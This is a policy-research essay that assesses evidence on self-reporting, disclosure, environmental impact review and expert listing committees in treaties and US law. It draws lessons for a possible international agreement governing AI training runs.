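The 1984 Convention against Torture bans torture and requires each party to report on its laws and practices, first within a year of joining and then at least every four years. A committee of ten independent experts questions the government's representatives about each report and publishes non-binding recommendations. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, scored all the reports states had filed. They gave each up to two points for admitting gaps in the law, up to three for admitting failings in practice, and one for useful statistics. The average score was 3.3 out of 6. They also scored how fully governments answered the committee's earlier criticisms.

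These scores measure candour, not accuracy. A government gets credit for small admissions, such as that prisoners get too little food, so it could score fairly well while hiding something much worse. Countries that had recently become democracies filed reports less often than others, but those reports were unusually candid. Creamer and Simmons had expected new governments to be willing to expose what their predecessors did. That reason for candour would not apply to a government describing its own current AI programme.

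The effect of reporting is hard to judge mainly because willing states report more. A government that has decided to stop torture may also start filing reports, and the reports may contribute nothing. Creamer and Simmons examined which states file and found that a country's torture record did not predict whether it filed, which suggests that the reporting states did not start out better behaved. But the estimate is imprecise. For each step on a three-step scale from frequent torture to none, it is compatible with roughly 60 per cent lower to 40 per cent higher odds of filing. Commitment clearly predicted filing, as states that let individuals complain directly to the committee had four to five times the odds of filing of otherwise similar states.

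Two later papers by the same scholars relate each country's rights record to its accumulated history of reports and reviews. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) covers torture, and *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) covers the convention on discrimination against women. In both, countries that had been through more rounds had better records, by a statistically significant margin. The size of the improvement is hard to put in everyday terms because researchers measure rights with ratings, such as the three-step torture scale, rather than counts of victims.

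The remaining problem is that a government's commitment may grow over time, leading it both to report more and to abuse less. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because reviews bring abuses to light and so can make a country's measured record worse while its conduct improves. On balance, the findings are good evidence against many critics' claim that self-reporting is useless, but weaker evidence about how much it achieves.

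If reporting does help, most of the pressure probably comes from inside the country. Non-governmental groups often send the committees "shadow reports" that correct the official account. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of 2018 research from the University of Pennsylvania's law school, counts 1,026 shadow reports on 182 state reports filed between 2007 and 2014. About a third came from domestic groups. In Argentina, legislators repeatedly cited the women's rights convention while passing reforms after a review in 2002. Mexican legislators cited it more than others in the region did, yet violence and discrimination against women persisted through Mexico's first twenty years in the convention. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, document these domestic routes in detail but say they have not tested whether each one causes the improvement.

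### Water, carbon and companies

Companies are easier to study than states because thousands of them report in the same format and the law often exempts some. Governments like disclosure laws partly because these laws are meant to improve environmental performance without a large administrative burden, as Bennear and Olmstead explain in *Information disclosure and drinking water quality*.

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of legal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publicise it more cheaply. The duty to mail reports cut the larger systems' violations by an estimated 30 to 44 per cent, and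 their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

These are big effects, but the utilities themselves take the samples that reveal violations. For larger systems, the bacteria standard depends on the share of samples that test positive, and in *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found evidence that some Massachusetts systems took extra samples to avoid breaking it. Some of the fall in violations may therefore reflect extra sampling rather than cleaner water. The 1996 law that introduced the reports also changed water regulation in other ways, which may have helped large utilities more than small ones.

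Studies of greenhouse gas reporting give smaller estimates, which are very similar to one another. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) and *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) both examine an American programme that has required large facilities to report their emissions since 2010 and publishes the data online. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports.

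| Study | Who had to disclose | Comparison | Estimated fall | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants emitting over 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Smaller, exempt plants | 7 per cent in the emission rate | Owners shifted emissions to exempt plants |
| Tomar | US industrial facilities | Emissions before and after publication | 7.9 per cent | Cheap gas was replacing coal in the same years |
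| Downar and colleagues | Listed companies incorporated in the UK | Other European companies | About 8 per cent | Britain began taxing fuel for power stations in the same year |

The shifting that Yang and colleagues detected weakens both the policy and the estimate of its effect. It lowers emissions at the plants that report and raises them at the plants used for comparison, so the programme looks more effective than it is. A developer with data centres in several countries could similarly shift activity to those that had not joined an AI agreement.

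Downar and colleagues took their emissions figures from the European carbon market, which already required independent verification, so a company could not produce the result just by changing how it wrote its annual report.

### Reported falls and measured pollution

The most famous disclosure programme is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the figures are public. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, and supporters of disclosure have cited the programme ever since.

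Nobody knows how much of that fall the inventory caused. No comparable figures exist for the years before it began, and Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990. More seriously, some of the reported fall may not have happened, because the law lets factories estimate their releases and does not require new measurements.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported drops did not always match those in the monitor readings. They also tested whether the reported figures followed Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements where about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it. That does not prove fraud, since careless rounding can also disturb the pattern, but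 both tests gave reasons to doubt the reports.

Koehler and Spengler (2007), in *The Toxic Release Inventory: Fact or Fiction?*, compared aluminium smelters' reports on one group of toxic compounds with independent estimates. They concluded that the reports were not a reliable guide to what the smelters had emitted. A plant that estimates its emissions can report a fall just by changing how it calculates them.

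Thresholds also distort reported totals. A factory whose use of a chemical falls just below the threshold stops reporting it, so its remaining releases disappear from the total. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Similarly, a developer could train just below a compute threshold, or call two stages of one training run separate runs, and the number of reported runs would fall without any change in the risk.

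Researchers discovered the problems with the inventory only because they had other measurements to compare with it. Many treaties provide no such measurements. Creamer and Simmons cite research showing that 85 of 227 arms control agreements have no monitoring more intrusive than self-reporting. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since inspectors visit declared sites and any party can request an inspection of another's facilities.

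### What made disclosure work

Disclosure seems to have done most where outsiders could compare the figures. Tomar found that facilities cut emissions once they could see how they compared with their peers, and that measuring their own emissions without seeing anyone else's did not have this effect. The American rule on conflict minerals began much less well. A 2010 law made companies disclose whether certain minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo, and Creamer and Simmons recount that early reports typically said the company could not tell. (They add that the duty still led some companies to trace their supplies, and that auditors learned to certify mines as conflict-free.)

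Governments could at least report AI training runs in a common unit, FLOP. A factory owner who finds that competitors pollute less has a reason to cut emissions, but a government that finds its rival is training larger models may decide to build more data centres. Between competitors, comparable figures could speed up the activity that the agreement was meant to restrain, unless they showed that the rival was further behind than feared.

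Disclosure also needs readers who can act on it. Customers can rarely change their water supplier, but they can complain to the local officials who often run it. Investors can sell their shares. Hamilton calculated in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the toxics inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. The United Nations has tried reporting without such an audience. In 1956 it asked members to report on human rights every three years, and the share that did so rose from half in the first round to over 80 per cent in the second. Creamer and Simmons still describe the exercise as ineffective, because the body that received the reports reviewed them only perfunctorily.

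The rival government would be the only attentive foreign reader of a secret report on military AI. It could do far more in response than a water customer can, including imposing sanctions or speeding up its own programme. But journalists, campaigners and legislators, who seem to bring about most of the change in the human rights cases, would never see the report.

Tomar's evidence suggests that companies compared themselves with their peers and cut emissions partly because they were concerned about future climate laws. The water utilities already had to meet standards, and their yearly reports told customers about each violation. The two human rights treaties prohibit torture and discrimination as well as requiring reports. The largest effect in these studies, and the only effects found for states, therefore come from reporting duties attached to substantive rules. This supports combining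 the two kinds of duty more than it supports starting with reports alone.

The American greenhouse gas programme is a closer match for an agreement that starts with procedural duties, because most of its facilities faced no federal cap on the emissions they reported. The estimated effect of reporting there is 7 or 8 per cent, and even that may depend on companies expecting a cap later. The United States and China would face no similar threat unless they agreed in advance to a trigger clause that neither could block.

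### From companies to governments

Even where all these conditions hold, the results for companies are a poor guide to what governments would do. Creamer and Simmons point out that domestic reporting systems are usually backed by some power to punish violators, whereas international bodies have very little power over states that fail to report. Companies also answer to shareholders, customers and courts they do not control, while a government can classify the information and writes the laws its own agencies must follow.

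The size of the effect is another problem. An 8 per cent fall in carbon emissions is useful because every tonne does some harm, but if the danger from AI comes mainly from the most capable models, a small average reduction in computation achieves very little. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues cite, an 8 per cent cut in a developer's training computation would delay a given model by about four weeks. Even a 44 per cent cut, the top of the range for water violations, would delay it by only about six months.

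The human rights findings are more relevant because they concern governments, and governments try hard to conceal torture. But a state that stops torturing people does not give its rivals a military advantage, whereas a state that slows its AI work might. Torture also leaves victims and witnesses who can contradict the official account, while the few engineers who know about a secret training run may risk prison if they speak. The benefits also seem to build up over repeated reviews, and a state that files on time under the torture convention submits its fourth report about thirteen years after joining.

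Political systems also matter. Among low-income countries, joining the women's convention improved women's health in democracies but not elsewhere. This finding is about joining a treaty rather than reporting under it, but it fits the idea that citizens must be free to use what a treaty gives them for it to have an effect. If so, an AI reporting duty, like a right to sue, would put more pressure on the American government than on the Chinese one.

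The domestic route could still work for civilian AI. An agreement could require governments to publish their reports on commercial models. It could also let researchers, employees and campaign groups send their own accounts to an expert committee, which would question officials in public. Readers could then compare the figures for companies in the same market and act on them, and the companies' own legislatures could threaten regulation. A secret government project would face none of these pressures.

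## What US environmental review shows about procedural laws

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires American federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. This is closer to a duty to assess an AI training run before it starts than the requirements in the disclosure studies, which made companies and governments report on things they were already doing. The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, or even to reject a disastrous one. It has still changed many projects, largely because agencies fear that a judge will halt the work if the study is poor. That fear has also made the studies longer and slower to complete.

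### How a review works

The Act covers major projects that a federal agency builds, pays for or permits. Its text is barely three pages long and leaves most of the procedure open. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the Act created, filled the gap with regulations in 1978. Under them, an agency went through these steps:

1. It checked whether the action belonged to a category, such as routine maintenance, that normally has no significant effect. If so, the review ended there with a "categorical exclusion".
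2. If not, it usually wrote a short environmental assessment to decide whether the effects would be significant. If they would not, it published a finding of no significant impact and went ahead.
3. If they would, it drafted a full environmental impact statement, which described the likely harm and compared the project with alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. It invited comments on the draft from the public and other agencies, and responded to them in the final version.
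5. An official signed a decision that explained the choice and named the option that would have been best for the environment.
6. Opponents could sue. A judge who found the study inadequate could cancel the approval, or stop work until the agency had done the study again.

The government repealed these regulations in 2025 and agencies now write their own, but the basic process remains. Few actions reach a full environmental impact statement. According to Mandelker's *The National Environmental Policy Act*, agencies prepare roughly a hundred short assessments for every full statement.

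One project that did was a ski resort in Washington State. In 1978 a company applied to build it on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest. The Forest Service wrote a statement of almost 150 pages that compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. The state's game department warned that the development could more than halve a herd of 30,000 mule deer. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15 per cent, but it included the state's estimate in the statement. In July 1984 the agency approved a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, and four local and environmental groups sued.

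### How the courts made the Act purely procedural

The Supreme Court used the ski resort case to settle a dispute that began in the early 1970s, when the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing nuclear plants. Under the commission's rules, a hearing board received the staff's environmental statement with each application but ignored it unless someone raised an environmental objection. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this as a mockery of the Act. It held that the board had to examine the statement whether or not anyone objected, and that delay and cost were no excuse. The judges called the Act's general goals flexible but its procedures strict. They also allowed challenges to a decision itself, but only where an agency had clearly given the environment too little weight.

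According to Wikipedia's article on *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the commission stopped all licensing of nuclear plants for 18 months while it rewrote its rules. It still licensed the Calvert Cliffs plant in 1974.

*Charting the Boundaries of NEPA's Substantive Mandate* (1980) notes that no plaintiff had yet won a case on substance alone. That year the US Supreme Court all but ruled out such a win in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), a dispute about 160 low-income flats in Manhattan. The federal housing department had concluded that another site would be better for the neighbourhood, but it kept the original one because moving would take at least two years. An appeals court ruled that environmental factors should be decisive. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because a court need only make sure that the agency has considered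 the environmental consequences. Thurgood Marshall, the only dissenter, objected that this left judges an "essentially mindless task", since an agency could consider environmental harm and then effectively ignore it.

Nine years later, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously said that the Forest Service could have approved a ski resort even if it expected the entire local deer herd to be lost, provided that it had followed the procedure. The Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. An agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm, but it does not have to adopt any of them.

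The justices also held that an agency does not have to analyse the worst case when it lacks the information to predict the harm. An earlier regulation had required that analysis, but the Council on Environmental Quality had replaced it with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence, partly to keep highly speculative harms from dominating decisions. That may be sensible when the harm is to deer, but an AI agreement that copied the American model would let a government leave out the outcomes that worry people most, unless the text specifically required it to analyse them.

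In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies still more freedom. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway board had studied the line but had not studied in detail the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. An appeals court cancelled the approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reinstated it by 8 votes to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that five justices told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a study covers and how detailed it is. They also ruled that agencies need not study separate projects made possible by the one under review. The other three justices would have ruled only that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry.

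Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that courts can still require agencies to study indirect effects, especially agencies with broader powers than the railway board. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error in the study. In an AI assessment, the equivalent question would be whether a state must study only the training run or also what others might do with the finished model. A study limited to the training run could miss most of the danger.

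### Whether the studies changed decisions

Serge Taylor's book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours. Mandelker considers it the most careful study of the Act's influence and says it found a moderately positive effect. Taylor measured success by changes in how the agencies made decisions, not by the condition of rivers and forests. He found that the Act worked best where environmental analysts had some independence and influence inside the agency while outsiders also put pressure on it.

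An agency that must study the effects of its dams on fish has to hire fisheries scientists. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) points out that those scientists probably care about fish and bring that concern into internal debates. Their position in the agency also matters. For *Structure and Process* (2017), Shapiro interviewed 16 people who worked on environmental assessments and 16 who worked on cost-benefit analyses. He found that more independent analysts were more likely to challenge their agency's preferred decision, but that independence also had drawbacks.

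The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a review after 25 years, judged the Act a success. It relied mainly on the opinions of 11 groups, including federal officials, businesses, academics and citizens. Because the council administered the Act itself, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise. It found that agencies often began an environmental review after they had effectively made the decision. They had spent years and millions of dollars on documents with little effect, and they rarely applied the Act to broad policies, where more options were still open.

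In one case in the council's review, a study seems to have changed a major decision. In the early 1990s the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. James Watkins, the energy secretary, postponed the choice. He told a House committee in 1992 that he thanked God for the Act, because without it the department might have had to accept a technology that was wrong for the country. A procedural duty can therefore help even in a weapons programme, if the person in charge wants a reason to wait.

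The council also describes a case in which the study did not prevent a harmful plan. Connecticut spent 12 years on an impact statement for a new expressway and then proposed a route that would have filled 77 acres of wetlands. The Army Corps stopped it in 1989 by refusing a permit under the Clean Water Act, partly because the state could widen the existing road instead. The permit requirement was a substantive control, separate from the environmental review, which the state then restarted.

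### Poor forecasts and promised safeguards

Even a study that comes early enough may contain poor predictions. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what happened once the projects went ahead. Fewer than a third of the forecasts matched the results without qualification. Few were plainly wrong, but often only because they were so vague. The study measured accuracy, and an inaccurate or vague forecast can still be useful if, for example, a warning about a river persuades an engineer to move a road. But forecasts like these would be a weak basis for setting limits later, and AI assessors know far less about advanced models than biologists know about rivers.

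Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, traces much of the trouble to the Act's reliance on predictions. Because anyone can dispute a prediction, agencies protect themselves from lawsuits with long, expensive and uninformative documents. He nevertheless thinks the Act improves many projects, because agencies want to avoid writing those documents. If an agency redesigns a project so that its effects are no longer significant, it can stop at the short assessment and avoid the slow and costly full statement. Lawyers call the result a "mitigated finding of no significant impact".

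Karkkainen therefore measures the outcome by whether the project's plans change. Mandelker repeats an estimate that agencies use these findings 90 per cent of the time. If so, the Act has its largest effect on projects that never receive a full statement, and researchers who read only the full statements will miss that effect.

But changing a plan does not always reduce harm. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) explains that agencies do not always carry out the measures they promise, and often do not check whether the measures worked. That year, the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance calling for measurable standards, monitoring and reporting. An AI developer could similarly promise strong safeguards in exchange for a lighter review, and without later inspections nobody else would know whether it had kept the promise.

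California's version of the law goes further than the federal one. It requires state and local agencies to reduce significant harm wherever feasible, according to *Perspectives on NEPA*. An AI agreement could include a similar duty. Parties could still choose their safeguards, but they would breach the agreement if they identified a feasible one and then did nothing.

### Lawsuits and delay

Critics and defenders of the Act both cite counts of lawsuits that seem to contradict each other. John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) reviewed 1,499 federal court cases. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) looked only at large energy and transport projects. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours faster permits for clean energy, studied appeals in a 2024 report. In a 2020 report, the Council on Environmental Quality measured how long full environmental impact statements took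 to complete.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | Share of decisions under the Act that led to a lawsuit, 2001 to 2013 | 1 in 450 |
| Bennon and Wilson | Share of 355 energy and transport projects with full statements, completed 2010 to 2018, that faced a lawsuit | 28 per cent overall, and nearly two-thirds of solar projects |
| Breakthrough Institute | Appeals court cases, 2013 to 2022 | Agencies won about 80 per cent; cases ended 4.2 years after the disputed study, on average |
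| Council on Environmental Quality | Time from the announcement of a full statement to the decision, 2010 to 2018 | Average 4.5 years, median 3.5 |

The results are compatible because they describe different groups of projects. A rate of 1 in 450 implies roughly 675,000 decisions over 13 years, nearly all of them on small projects. Opponents sue over the large ones. For AI, the large projects matter most, so the 28 per cent rate is probably the better guide to how often a similar law would lead to a lawsuit.

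None of these figures shows how much delay the Act caused. An agency may spend four years on a statement while the developer also looks for money, redesigns the project and applies for other permits. The Forest Service had a draft of its ski resort study in 1982 but held back the final version until 1984, while Congress decided whether to protect the mountain as wilderness. Those two years would count as review time in the official figures.

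Stories about individual projects have the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, written by lawyers for mining interests, blames NEPA for a 17-year delay at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska. But the dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was over a Clean Water Act permit, so at least some of the delay came from a law with substantive limits.

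The agencies' high success rate in court is also weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. Agencies may win because they have spent an extra year adding pages to the study. They can also withdraw or redo a weak study before a judge rules on it. Counts of lawsuits also leave out the time and money agencies spend guarding against suits that are never filed.

### What would have happened without the Act

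To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to know what agencies would have done without it. The Act applied to every federal agency from 1 January 1970, so there was no exempt group to compare them with. Public concern about pollution was rising at the same time, and within four years Congress had also passed major laws on air, water and endangered species. If the Army Corps redesigned a dam in 1975, the reason could have been the Act, one of these other laws or public concern.

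Projects that nobody proposed are missing too. SCOTUSblog quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the 2025 majority opinion, as saying that fewer projects reach the finish line or even "the starting line" because of how courts have enforced the Act. He may be right, but no record shows what those projects were. Some would have been useful railways and power lines. Others would have been dams that an engineer dropped after realising what the study would reveal, which a supporter of the Act would count as its greatest success.

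Supporters believe the Act improves decisions mainly because officials know they will have to describe the harm in public, so they choose better plans before they start writing. Taylor's findings and the redesigned projects both support this. Critics reply that agencies often choose first and write afterwards, as the council admitted in its own review. Both happen, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often each does.

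Critics believe the Act mostly adds delay, and the lawsuits against solar farms show that the Act can delay projects that help the environment. Defenders reply that most projects get through quickly. Columbia Law School cites research by David Adelman, who found that most federal energy projects qualify for streamlined review or avoid federal regulation altogether. This reply is convincing for ordinary projects but less so for the large ones that Bennon and Wilson studied.

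The ski resort shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. Its backers won in the Supreme Court, but nobody ever built it. The years of litigation may have helped end the plan, but so may later disputes over water and changes in the developers' finances. If delay did stop the resort, it benefited the deer, although critics call delay the Act's main fault.

A delay restrains people only while it lasts and affects harmless projects as well as harmful ones, although anyone who wants an AI agreement to restrain dangerous work might welcome some delay. A government that wants to slow the largest training runs by two years could write a two-year waiting period into the agreement, which would be more honest and predictable than causing the same delay through paperwork.

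### Whether the procedures were easy to revise

The argument for starting with procedural duties assumes that governments can correct them fairly easily. The Act should be a favourable case for this assumption, because Congress can amend it without asking any other country. Yet the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has amended it only a few times since 1969, although it usually considers hundreds of bills that would affect environmental review each term.

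The reviews grew much longer in the meantime, although Congress never voted for that. The ski resort statement had almost 150 pages before its appendices, but by the late 2010s the average final statement had more than 600. Judges repeatedly found effects that agencies should have studied, and agencies added material to protect themselves.

Congress did try to shorten environmental reviews. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that campaigns against heavy regulation, says a 2015 law that set up a council to speed up permits achieved little. In 2023 Congress limited most full environmental impact statements to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limit excludes appendices, so an agency can move material there. The foundation says the deadline also has little effect because of its exceptions, as one company found when it tried to enforce it. In 2025 Congress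 offered developers a one-year deadline if they paid 125 per cent of the review's cost.

Mandelker, writing in 2010, found the regulations almost the same as in 1978. The first Trump administration rewrote them in 2020, and the Biden administration reversed much of that in 2022 and 2024. In November 2024 an appeals court declared that the council had never had the power to issue binding regulations. In January 2025 Trump ordered the council to propose repealing the regulations. The repeal took effect that April, and the council made it final in January 2026.

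The procedures hardly changed for four decades, then changed four times in about five years. New evidence about which reviews worked had little to do with either the long stability or the later changes. The later changes followed elections, and they show that when a procedural duty is very easy to revise, a government that dislikes it can remove most of it just as easily.

Limits in US environmental law have not been obviously harder to correct than procedural duties. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency has often missed that schedule, but it tightened the limit on ozone in 1997, 2008 and 2015 as evidence of harm accumulated. Requiring regular reviews of the science seems to have mattered more than whether the rule was procedural.

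### What carries over to treaties

The Act became powerful because ordinary citizens could ask a domestic court to halt a project. Most treaties have nothing similar. In the river cases described earlier, the International Court of Justice did not stop the mill or the road.

Congress may not have intended courts to have this role. The Act has no clause about lawsuits, so opponents of a project rely on a general 1946 law that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Mandelker finds some signs that Congress expected agencies to judge their own compliance, and Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that the justices raised the same possibility in 2025. Without *Calvert Cliffs* and the rulings that followed it, the Atomic Energy Commission could have kept a system in which hearing boards did not read the environmental statement. A government assessing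 its own AI projects under a treaty would start with the same freedom to judge its own compliance, and a court would be unlikely to remove that freedom.

American courts have also done little about secret projects. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents wanted the Navy to publish an impact statement for a site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it kept any there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a statement, and that judges could not examine whether it had followed the Act, because a trial would reveal the secret. A classified training run would probably get similar treatment. The Act would not cover most private training runs, because a company that trains a model with its own money on its own computers usually needs no federal approval.

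A treaty could still borrow the parts of the Act that depend less on judges. It could require each government to employ qualified assessors who do not report to the team that builds the model, and to consult them while the design can still change. Taylor's work suggests that such assessors can influence a project from inside, but the agencies he studied also faced lawsuits and public criticism, and nobody knows how much influence their assessors would have kept without that pressure.

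The incentive to redesign projects would be harder to reproduce in an AI agreement. American agencies change their plans to avoid a full environmental impact statement because it is slow, public and open to challenge in court. If an AI assessment were quick and secret, and nobody could challenge it, a developer would have little reason to make a model safer just to avoid one.

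## How expert committees turn procedures into binding controls

Some treaties give expert assessments more force than an American environmental study, which leaves the agency free to go ahead as planned whatever the findings. These treaties list dangerous items in an annex and state in advance which duties apply to all of them. Adding an item, known as listing, extends those duties to it without a new treaty, and most parties do not have to ratify anything.

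The effect of listing a chemical depends on the duties a treaty attaches to listing. Most countries belong to both the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, and both treaties rely on committees of experts chosen by governments. Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention gives importing countries the right to make an informed decision about whether to accept it, while listing under the Stockholm Convention obliges the parties to eliminate or restrict it.

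### A list that leads to bans

The Stockholm Convention deals with persistent organic pollutants, which are poisonous chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. It began with 12, including DDT, and states had already phased out most of them. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce the accidental by-products in Annex C. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), sets out how a chemical gets onto a list:

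1. Any party nominates a chemical. The secretariat checks only that the file is complete.
2. The review committee, which has 31 members, screens the chemical for persistence, build-up in living things, long-distance travel and harm.
3. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty may not stop the proposal.
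4. The committee writes a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls, their costs and the alternatives to the chemical.
5. The conference of the parties decides whether to list the chemical, and with what exemptions.

The committee decides by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, and the conference by a three-quarters vote. If the committee rejects a proposal twice, the party that made it can appeal to the conference.

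UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, went through every stage. Switzerland nominated it in May 2020. According to the *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, the committee passed it at screening in January 2021 and found a year later that it warranted global action. The committee recommended listing it in September 2022, as IISD reported, and the parties agreed in May 2023. But governments have a year to opt out of a listing, and that year starts only when the United Nations formally notifies them, which it did on 26 February 2024. The ban therefore took effect in February 2025, 57 months after the nomination, and more than half of that time came after the committee's recommendation.

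The committee has taken longer over other chemicals, spending ten years on one group of chlorinated paraffins before it recommended a ban. It moved faster on endosulfan, a pesticide it first considered in 2008 and the parties listed in 2011, because it was willing to outvote dissenting members at all three stages. In 2025, by contrast, members from China, India and the Maldives objected to the risk profile for a group of brominated dioxins, and the committee put off its decision for a year.

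The parties have listed all 22 of the chemicals and chemical groups that the committee has recommended, which brings the total to 34. No other treaty in this section better supports the idea that experts can extend limits as evidence arrives. But the perfect record can also be explained by governments' ability to ask for an exemption or opt out, which leaves those that dislike a ban with little reason to block it.

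Governments use exemptions freely. In spring 2025, the parties listed three chemicals or groups with exemptions well beyond those the committee had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). One group, the medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, may remain in some military paints until 2041. The European Union asked the other parties to stop bypassing the committee, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself sought defence exemptions for that group. Later that year, committee members complained that some industries, including defence, had not given them the information they needed. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect that military laboratories will also fail to provide needed information.

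### Who is actually bound

Eighteen parties, including Australia, Canada, China, India, Russia and South Korea, declared on joining that no new listing would bind them until they had separately accepted it. The United Nations' treaty register, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows that acceptance can take years. China accepted the 2015 and 2017 listings in March 2023, and India accepted some of the 2009 listings in December 2020. The register shows no acceptance by Australia of any listing. The United States, which along with China matters most for AI, signed the convention in 2001 but has never ratified it.

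Everyone else is bound unless they object within the year. Many objections only delay acceptance. The European Commission (2003) proposed that the EU automatically opt out of a listing if its own law was not ready, to avoid breaking the treaty. The EU opted out of a ban on one flame retardant in November 2014, promised to accept it the following August, and did so in April 2016.

An opt-out can also reveal a mistake. Airlines had assured the committee that they were giving up UV-328, but after the parties agreed to ban it, the chemical turned up in tapes and adhesives for nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only eight or nine grams. Britain, the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and Ethiopia all opted out. In May 2025 the parties added an exemption for aircraft that expires by the end of 2030. They had never before reopened a listing to add an exemption,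 and many of them worried that companies would now keep quiet during reviews and ask for exceptions afterwards. Still, they corrected a substantive limit within three months of its taking effect, far faster than the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have revised a reporting form.

### A list that leads to notices

The Rotterdam Convention requires much less of its parties. Once a chemical is on its list, each country says whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must make their companies respect the answer. Listing does not require anyone to stop making or using the chemical. A review usually starts when countries in two different regions report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical at home. The convention's expert committee checks those reports, drafts guidance for importers and recommends listing. The conference of the parties must then agree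 to the listing by consensus.

The history of chrysotile, or white asbestos, suggests that states do not accept these notices more readily than bans. The expert committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met every criterion, but a few of them have blocked the listing ever since. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam were among the objectors in 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2011). In 2017, the opponents were Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe, according to the campaign magazine Hazards. Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled* names six for 2023, with Pakistan as a newcomer. Six countries opposed the listing again in 2025. Canada had dropped its opposition after its asbestos mines closed, but listing requires consensus, so a single country can still block it.

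In 2023, supporters of listing tried to get round the rule by proposing a second list for chemicals that the experts had recommended but a minority had blocked. The list would have applied only to countries that ratified it. Creating it required an amendment to the treaty, which, unlike a listing, can pass over a minority's objections with three-quarters of the votes. The amendment narrowly failed. Two years later Kazakhstan, a regular opponent of listing, proposed dropping any item from the agenda if it was still unresolved after three meetings. This would have let a country defeat a listing by blocking it for three meetings, and Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

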